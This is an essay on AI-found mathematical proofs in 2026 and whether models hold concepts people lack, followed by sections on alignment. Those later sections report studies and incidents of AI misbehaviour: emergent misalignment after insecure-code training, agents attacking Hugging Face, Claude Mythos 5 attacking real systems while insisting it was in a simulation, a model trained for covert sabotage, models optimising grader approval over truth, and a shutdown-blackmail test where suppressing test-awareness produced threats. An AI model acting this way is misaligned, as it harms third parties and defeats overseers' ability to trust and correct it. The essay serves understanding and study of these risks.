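Computers can check mathematics more easily than almost anything else, and in 2026 AI solved hundreds of problems that people had not solved. The models had no human solutions to copy, but every technique they used could still have come from earlier human work. The ideas in each proof are therefore better evidence of whether AI produced something new than the fact that the problem was open.

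An open problem may also have an answer that everyone has overlooked. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* notes that many AI solutions to problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to be less original than they seemed.

### Two conjectures of Paul Erdős

In a primitive set of whole numbers, no member divides another. The primes form one such set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Erdős gave each set a score by adding 1 ÷ (n × log n) for every member n. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest score, about 1.64. Erdős also conjectured that as the smallest number in the set grows, the highest possible score falls towards 1. Lichtman had tried to prove this too but got stuck.

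In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had applied to this kind of question. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), people had followed Erdős in treating the problem as one about probability, while the model's proof took less than a page. Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down.

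Price gave the model only the problem statement. Lichtman says the model's write-up was poor and an expert had to work out what it meant before he and Tao wrote a shorter version.

A simple version of the inheritance account does not easily explain this case, because a model that only imitated mathematicians would probably have started with the standard moves, as they all had. The formula came from human mathematics, and the model added the decision to use it here.

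The second problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we scale it well. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and we can shrink the grid until that distance is one unit. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give each of these points even more neighbours. Erdős thought that no arrangement could beat such grids by much, and conjectured an upper limit of n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant.

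In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that exceed this limit. The model used algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factor in larger number systems. For example, 5 is prime among the whole numbers, but it equals (2 + √−1) × (2 − √−1) once we allow √−1. Such factorisations determine how many ways a number can be written as the sum of two squares, so the subject was already relevant to Erdős's grids.

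*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, explains that people had missed the answer because most mathematicians expected the grid to be close to the best possible arrangement, so they tried to prove the conjecture, not disprove it. An expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but such experts had no particular reason to work on this problem. The number theorist Arul Shankar was more impressed, and said the proof showed that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Both views can be right, since seeing that a distant field applies to a problem can take ingenuity even when everything in that field is already known.

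### Counterexamples and borrowed tools

In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems. Finding all ten cost roughly $2,000 at the company's usual prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One solution proved that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in the study of symmetry. Two other models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, then proved the same result in ordinary chats. That could mean that capable models tend to find the same mathematics, or only that a problem gets easier once people know a model can solve it.

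The Schneier on Security essay, written that month, divides the results so far into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Its main counterexample, to the Jacobian conjecture, was hard to find among a huge number of possibilities but easy to check. The essay argues that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company Axiom, had told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

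Solutions to harder problems soon followed. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem is to determine whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day, and in November they posted a 79-page paper on the case with no outside force.

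### A strip without zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so it carries information about all the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Every zero outside one well-understood group has a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that the real part of each of these zeros is exactly 1/2.

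The zeros determine how accurately we can estimate the number of primes below x. A zero with real part β can cause an error of very roughly x^β in the standard estimate. If x is 10^16, a zero with real part 7/8 could cause an error of around 10^14, while zeros with real part 1/2 cause errors of around 10^8, a million times smaller.

Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a margin next to real part 1, and the margin got thinner as the imaginary part grew. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the statement that the margin has a constant width. The proof excludes zeros with real part above 7/8. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that a second manuscript used another method to prove a weaker limit of 11/12. Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich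 as saying that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

The proof was one of 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model solved fewer than one in ten. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) says most solutions came from a single prompt and took an average of three hours' worth of computing, though the quasi-Riemann proof was an exception. If a comparison of the solved and unsolved problems showed that the model failed mainly where no existing tool fits, that would suggest it was recombining what it had read.

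People contributed to the quasi-Riemann result. kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, notes that the work drew on techniques developed by the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, and that people edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable.

Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. But he told the Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things that people had "toyed with" without having "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. Mathematicians with the capacity to try an approach may still avoid it if it could waste five years, whereas a failed attempt takes a model only a few hours. Some of AI's apparent originality may come from how quickly it can try unpromising ideas.

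### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a version that covers a wider family of functions. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic. Programmers have written independent versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The checker can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced the next day that the proof was correct. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says the checks also confirmed that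 the code states the hypothesis properly and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software.

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the letter in which Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a similar statement about number systems with a finite number of elements, q. There, the question is how many solutions an equation has. The expected number is about q, and the aim is to show that the error is no larger than a modest multiple of √q. In outline, the method has three steps:

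1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there to a high order, m. For example, (x − 3)² is zero at 3 to order 2, because x − 3 divides it twice.
2. Count the zeros. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros if we count each zero of order m as m zeros, so the equation has at most D ÷ m solutions.
3. Choose m to make this limit as low as possible. In a simplified version, the limit is q + q/m + m. If q is 10,000, an order of 10 gives 11,010, an order of 100 gives 10,200, and an order of 1,000 gives 11,010 again. The best choice is 100, which is √q.

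Stepanov used derivatives to check that a zero has a high order. We can differentiate polynomials but not whole numbers such as 12, so his method did not carry over to ordinary primes.

Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different set of symmetries. Mathematicians have used theta lifts for decades, but each lift in this chain serves the same purpose as one extra order of vanishing in Stepanov's argument. To study the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this will make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", then adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" If each lift corresponds to one order of vanishing, Stepanov's argument suggests that the best number of lifts should again be a square root.

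Alpöge chose the approach, and his contribution was large at the start and small near the end. He had been combining two ideas, one of them already new, in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he says there were tens of surprises like the √X chain. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge also admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics.

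Claude's starting point was also partly the work of another AI. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins with a determinant related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. Mathematicians normally build on one another's results, and models can now build on results that no person produced. As machines produce more of the literature, it will become less accurate to say that models inherit what they know from people.

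### What mathematicians have found inside

Keating's first impression was that the November proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the October one. James Maynard, also at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was "a deep conceptual kind of theory-building breakthrough" and how much used existing techniques. In March, Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It is not yet clear which of these Claude and Alpöge found.

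Later analysis suggests a connection. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, which link the primes to elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. These are all old subjects, and Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. A whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so being both highly divisible and small tightly limits what an object can be. Stepanov's polynomials work in much the same way, with the order of the zeros in place of divisibility and the degree in place of size.

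This does not rule out a new concept. Rubinstein wrote the account with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and a 265-page version from 22 November still lacked readable proofs of several steps. A first explanation also tends to describe anything new in familiar terms, because its readers know no others. But if the 15 steps hold up, specialists can follow the core of the proof.

ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the proof's original 17 million lines of code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Much of the code is therefore known mathematics, but the final argument still takes more than a million lines, which could contain many new ideas.

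Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Claude wrote the code under the researchers' direction. Sernau says the method was to replace definitions with their full contents until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplify that, and then pack it into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The team also published a version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read.

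### New combinations, new concepts and unreadable proofs

The proof's length, originality and intelligibility are separate matters, though early reports of 17 million lines made it sound alien. The table distinguishes four things a surprising AI proof might be.

| What the proof might be | How to recognise it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new combination of known tools | Every important tool was already in print | Primitive sets, unit distances and, on Keating's reading, much of the quasi-Riemann proof |
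| A new concept | Mathematicians adopt it and use it on other problems | No agreed example; the chain of theta lifts is a candidate |
| A proof too long to read | It becomes readable after people or programs shorten it | The original Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, at least in part |
| A proof that people cannot understand | It stays obscure after specialists have shortened it and tried to explain it | No established example |

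The boundary between combining known ideas and introducing a new concept is blurred. Negative numbers let people subtract three from two, and they count as a new concept because people went on using them everywhere. A clever combination can become a concept in the same way. The primitive-set proof used an old formula, but Tao said of it that "we have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy". It may take years to see whether a proof has introduced a concept, because that depends on how mathematicians use it afterwards.

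The theta-lift chain has had an early test of this kind. On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Its proof assumes three results instead of deriving them in Lean, and people still need to check that these match the published theorems. If the extension holds, the idea works beyond the problem it was made for, as a useful concept should.

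Length is poor evidence of alien thinking, because people have produced enormous proofs too. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 journal pages. Alpöge said a written version of the new proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and admitted that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material. Two attempts to write out the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language, both made with a lot of AI help, run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Nobody has fully reviewed either, but specialists have read proofs of that length before.

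If people truly could not understand a proof, they could still check each step, but every attempt to explain why the theorem is true would end up about as long as the proof itself. That would be good evidence for the new-kind account. The November proof has so far gone the other way, since it became more than 200 times shorter in five days and its main idea fits in a paragraph. However, 76,000 lines of code are not an explanation, and even a short proof can be hard to understand.

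### Whether a proof has to be understood

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof nobody can understand lacks what mathematicians want from proofs. A formal proof makes every inference explicit so that a machine can check it. The proofs in textbooks and journals leave gaps and contain small mistakes, but people can grasp their ideas, share them and use them to develop the subject. Mathematicians often trust one another about whether such a proof is correct, but in principle anyone can check the argument alone and believe the theorem without relying on anybody's word. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to stop treating formal proof as the ideal.

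The argument is especially strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because hardly anyone doubted it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told The New York Times, according to the Hindustan Times. Radziwiłł, whose earlier techniques had helped with the quasi-Riemann result, said the new proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

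Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, agrees that understanding is the goal but defends the release. He thinks that proving a result and understanding the proof have become separate, and that having a proof makes understanding easier to reach. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. Borrowing a comparison from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he likens what Alpöge did to taking the right book off the shelf in a library that holds every possible book.

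What happened in the weeks after the announcement supports Calegari. Researchers could make bold attempts to shorten the argument because they could check immediately in Lean whether a change had broken it, and they did not have to worry that they were studying a mistake. Charton thinks people can use Lean both to check human proofs and to turn machine proofs into sketches and smaller steps that a mathematician can follow. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that this work supplies what the original release lacked. They object to stopping at the Lean code, and Calegari seems to agree.

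Neither side's position settles where Claude's ideas came from, because how well a proof is written doesn't show whether a person would have had its ideas. The first version of the primitive-set proof, for example, was badly written but contained ordinary ideas.

### Ideas that people could have had but probably would not

People can understand some ideas that they are unlikely to think of themselves. Artiles and colleagues define an "alien space of science" made up of research directions that make scientific sense but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Pierucci and colleagues point out that "alien" here refers to the probability of discovery. Once somebody states such an idea, scientists can understand it, test it and build on it, unlike a concept that people could not grasp at all.

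The unit distance proof fits this definition well. The few people who knew the right number theory were working on other things, and most of those who studied the problem expected the opposite result. The primitive-set proof fits too, since experts did study the problem but copied one another's first step. These obstacles came from how mathematicians divide up their work and pass on habits, not from a limit of the human mind. A model trained on work from every field can overcome the division between fields without thinking in a new way.

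Yates compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which professional players had never considered but could appreciate afterwards. Judging from Alpöge's description, the comparison fits the √X chain. Few people would have tried a chain of theta lifts that grows with the size of the problem, but Alpöge thought it obvious once he had seen it. According to the Hindustan Times, he later wrote that the problem "should be easy" and blamed its difficulty on the way mathematicians currently set things up, which he called "just dumb".

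If he is right, other people might have reached the result by themselves. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had already worked for almost 12 years without AI on a proof for an even wider family of functions. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that his 940-page draft came out hours after Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than he had planned, and that readers using AI models soon reported problems in it. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, says the approach is completely different from Claude's.

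If Masullo can repair the draft, mathematicians will be able to compare a proof that a person found alone with one that a machine mostly found. Shared concepts would be weak evidence of convergence, because the person and the machine started from the same literature. But two complete proofs with little in common would count against a strong form of the convergence account, since they would show that the same problem can be solved with different ideas.

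## Whether AI has concepts people lack, and what follows for alignment

Specialists could follow the main ideas in several of the AI proofs of 2026 after working through them. But a model that writes mathematics people can understand might still rely on distinctions they have no concept for. This matters most for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because people state their instructions, values and safety checks in human concepts.

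A company that wants an honest model might write down what honesty means, reward answers that graders consider honest, and search the network for signs of deception. The model might instead learn to avoid statements that a grader could refute. Honesty and this rule produce the same answers whenever the graders know the truth, so training would appear to succeed, but the model could start to mislead people on the first subject where it knew more than they did. This rule is easy to describe once someone thinks of it, but a rule that people had no words for would be much harder to look for.

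### Yudkowsky's map of possible minds

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, on which all human minds fit inside one tiny circle. He argued that people forget how small the circle is because they rarely deal with minds outside it. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a complex organ that needs many genes can work only if nearly everyone has them. Human brains therefore share one basic design, which lets people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Doing the same with a machine of a different design would mislead them.

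In one of his examples, a network learns from photographs to recognise smiling people. If a powerful AI had the goal of producing whatever this network recognised, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The network would have sorted every training photograph correctly, but its concept of a smile would differ from ours in cases the photographs didn't include.

The number of possible ways of thinking is weak evidence about how any particular AI thinks. Nearly all possible sequences of letters are gibberish, yet nearly every book in a library makes sense because people wrote it. Training a network on human writing might similarly lead it to think in human ways.

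In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting what people write may take abilities that the writers lacked. Researchers can easily write the results section of a paper because they have seen what happened, but a model that has to predict the results before reading them has a much harder task. Predicting people also doesn't require being like them, just as a bartender can learn what a drunk customer will say next without drinking. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training leaves an AI with strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour during training.

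Under this argument, a good predictor of people need not resemble them, but it still could. People often predict what a friend will do by imagining being that friend, and reproducing some human reasoning might also be an efficient way for a network to predict people. Han and colleagues found a brain-like division of labour in language models, which suggests that at least some human-like organisation develops.

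### Shared concepts as a route to human values

Wentworth drew a more hopeful conclusion from natural abstractions, the compact summaries of the world that he expects many kinds of mind to learn. If human values are such a summary, or a combination of several, a model that predicts people well should already represent them, because values affect much of what people do. Developers would then only have to direct the model towards that concept, which might take far less training than teaching it from scratch. In 2022 he suggested finding the concept inside a network and making it the target of the network's own search for plans.

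But the model will also represent other things, including what its graders approve of. Suppose the graders misjudge 3 answers in every 100. A model that optimises for approval can earn the reward on all 100, while one that optimises for what people value loses it on 3, so training favours the first. Even if a model shares our concept of what people value, training could still lead it to optimise for something else.

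The evidence for shared concepts is also strongest for broad categories. Networks that label the same photographs as cars may still differ on finer distinctions, and human values often depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between consenting and giving in.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more specific reason to expect human-like behaviour. It compares a language model to an author. To continue a story in which a woman asks a rival for a job reference, a model must track what both characters want. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

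If this is right, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would behave that way. This would explain a result called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, so the training made the whole character more malicious. When the requests asked for insecure code, the model learned to write it without becoming malicious in general.

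OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces the effect to a feature in the model that represents a misaligned persona. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text, and researchers can make the model behave better by weakening the feature or worse by strengthening it.

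Models have also acted like human or fictional characters when nobody wanted them to. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When experimenters started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about its secret goal, the model said its goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of rogue AIs in fiction.

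The opposing view compares the network to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the Assistant is the mask, and the network behind it has goals that may make no sense to people. The view at the other extreme compares the network to an operating system that runs the Assistant character and has no goals of its own.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches between personas. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to simulate a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives users although none of its characters is lying, so a search for a dishonest character would find nothing.

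An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the purest form of the operating-system view. Researchers gave the model an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability question, which the Assistant prefers, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The network may have preferences of its own, as the shoggoth view holds, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text that the network writes.

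Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal without any human characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can produce goals unrelated to personas. For a language model, reusing a character it has already learned is easier, but this may matter less as the amount of reinforcement learning grows, or in settings that suit no human character, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

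### Pachocki's objection

Pachocki argues that because machine intelligence arises so differently from human intelligence, developers cannot assume that an AI will follow human principles by default or extend them to new situations as a person would. He considers this the central problem of alignment, since more capable models work with higher-level concepts and in settings less like their training.

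His example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents still avoided manipulating people, but they did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. A person who understood why manipulation was wrong would probably have seen that the attack was wrong for the same reasons.

Pachocki also doubts that selecting a good character is enough, because with enough training on very hard objectives, a model with good intentions can learn to reinterpret its principles to allow whatever achieves the goal. Pierucci and colleagues describe a possible case. In 2026 Anthropic investigated security exercises in which a faulty set-up had let Claude models reach real computer systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't, and making it clearer that the systems were real did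 not reliably stop its attacks.

This is evidence that a good character may not survive further training, but the behaviour is not very alien, because people also talk themselves into convenient beliefs. Different origins can produce similar results, as with the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately. Pachocki's argument is a good reason for developers to test how a model generalises, but they can't use it to predict the results.

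### Counting possible distinctions

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "alien", which Pierucci and colleagues separate into several senses. An AI can be alien in its origin and abilities, which is what Pachocki means, or in its goals, like the shoggoth. It can also have ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand, as in the unit distance proof. None of these senses requires a concept that people cannot grasp. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a stronger possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations.

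They support the idea with a counting argument. Every property a network's internal state could have divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. A network with N possible states has 2^N such divisions, far more than the number of short written descriptions.

The gap appears even with ten neurons that can each be on or off. They have 2^10, or 1,024, possible states, so there are 2^1,024 possible divisions, or about 10^308. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10^148 strings of 100 characters, so almost none of the divisions has a description that short. If the number of states is infinite, as in the usual mathematical idealisation, some divisions have no finite description. This is because we can number all the finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Cantor's theorem implies that no such list can cover every division.

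The arithmetic is correct, but it is not evidence that a network has alien concepts, because it applies equally to ten light switches, which have none. Pierucci and colleagues accept that nearly all the divisions are arbitrary groupings that the network never uses. They say only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts.

The infinite version is also weak because every distinction that a trained network actually computes has a finite description, namely the network's weights and a note of where to look. So none of these distinctions can be among those that Cantor's theorem shows to be indescribable. People may still be unable to understand a list of billions of weights, but counting strings doesn't measure whether they can.

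The proposed experiments are more useful than the counting. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that recurs across many inputs, alter it, and check for a specific effect on behaviour that random alterations do not produce. Only then would they ask what the pattern means. The paper gives only hypothetical examples, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. Even this feature can be roughly described in human terms, since each case involves a broken expectation.

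A pattern that nobody can label may lie outside human concepts, or people may not have thought of the right description yet. The faint patterns that help image networks recognise cats could be of either kind.

Pierucci and colleagues are right that most research would miss such patterns. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as deception, and look for it inside the model, so they would find human concepts even if the model had many others. Training AI agents together could also make their concepts less human. In one earlier experiment, agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for succeeding at a task. Agents' internal concepts might likewise drift towards whatever helps them coordinate.

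### How much of a network people can read

If models relied heavily on alien concepts, many parts of a network should make no sense to researchers who try to label them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most parts do make sense. For years, the standard example of an unreadable neuron was one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

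In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, from IBTimes UK, gives a preliminary estimate of nearly 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

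Other research supports using single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders can. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too hard to interpret. The paper uses this result to build a method that traces computation through individual neurons and locates the circuits that cause a model's behaviour.

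Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. He also worries that understanding individual neurons won't be enough to understand the whole model. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Similarly, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether even a very large catalogue of readable features would fully describe a model.

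The neuron results make it less likely that a network consists mostly of alien concepts, but the percentages probably overstate how familiar its concepts are. People who label neurons look for familiar descriptions, so they may accept one that only roughly fits. One of Cammarata's language neurons responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but few people would have grouped "iy" with "do it yourself".

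The unexplained part could also be large in absolute terms. In a model with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative side, 3 per cent of the sides would be 60,000. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, one of the persona model's proponents, as saying that a large fraction of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### The activity that a model can put into words

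Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it matters how much of that hidden activity people can translate into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to measure this in Claude. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the network's activity would affect the chance of producing that token at any later point, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gave each token its own direction inside the network. They could split the activity at any moment into a combination of these directions, usually no more than 25, and a remainder.

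The word-linked part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity. To test what this part did, the researchers asked Claude to think silently of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Claude answered, they swapped its choice for another item by making changes of equal size in different parts of the network's activity.

| What the researchers swapped | Typical share of the concept's representation | New item reached the model's top five answers |
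|---|---|---|
| The word directions alone | Not applicable | 88% |
| The word-linked part of the concept | 6–7% | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | About 93% | 5% |

Claude also uses the word-linked part to reason. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active before Claude answered 8, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. After they removed the most active word-linked patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently but could hardly do multi-step reasoning.

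The other 90 per cent can still contain familiar information. In another test, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word-linked part. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the rest of the network evidently contained the fact that the passage was in Spanish. People similarly speak grammatically without being able to state most of the rules.

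The method can't show whether Claude has concepts that people lack, because it starts from the vocabulary and works mainly for concepts that fit in a single token. It would therefore miss any concept that has no word.

### What each account would mean for alignment

Alignment would be easiest in some ways if the inheritance account were right. A model that learned from people would already have concepts such as honesty and harm, and researchers could hope to recognise them inside it. But it would also inherit the rest of what people have written, including stories about AI turning against its makers. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Marks and colleagues report that the resulting assistants behaved worse with more descriptions of bad AI behaviour in that text and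 better with more descriptions of good behaviour.

Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AI to the training data. They think this is especially important for traits that human characters seldom need, such as comfort with being shut down or with having many copies of oneself.

The convergence account has a different advantage, which is that human concepts should remain useful even for systems that learn little from human text. It is encouraging that grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. But two chess players can share the concept of king safety while one attacks the king that the other is defending. Similarly, a capable AI may have to understand what people value to predict what they do, but it can understand those values without sharing them.

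People would have the least to rely on if the new-kind account were right and the differences extended to concepts. A model could follow an instruction in every test and then apply it unexpectedly elsewhere, and a search for deception could miss a harmful pattern that people wouldn't call deception. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers struggle to predict or rule out dangerous behaviour when they don't understand a model's internal mechanisms. Pierucci and colleagues want methods for detecting, testing and restricting internal patterns that nobody yet understands. Pachocki thinks companies should scale up their systems only as far as confidence in safety allows, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce this.

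A model could be dangerous even if all its concepts were human. Swindlers, for example, need to understand honesty and trust very well to deceive people. Anthropic examined a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. Even on ordinary programming requests, its activity included patterns linked to the words "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". The model represented its harmful aim in human concepts, which helped researchers detect it.

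Anthropic also placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" became active as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and others linked to tests, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Claude's good behaviour therefore depended at least partly on recognising the test, not only on understanding what blackmail is.
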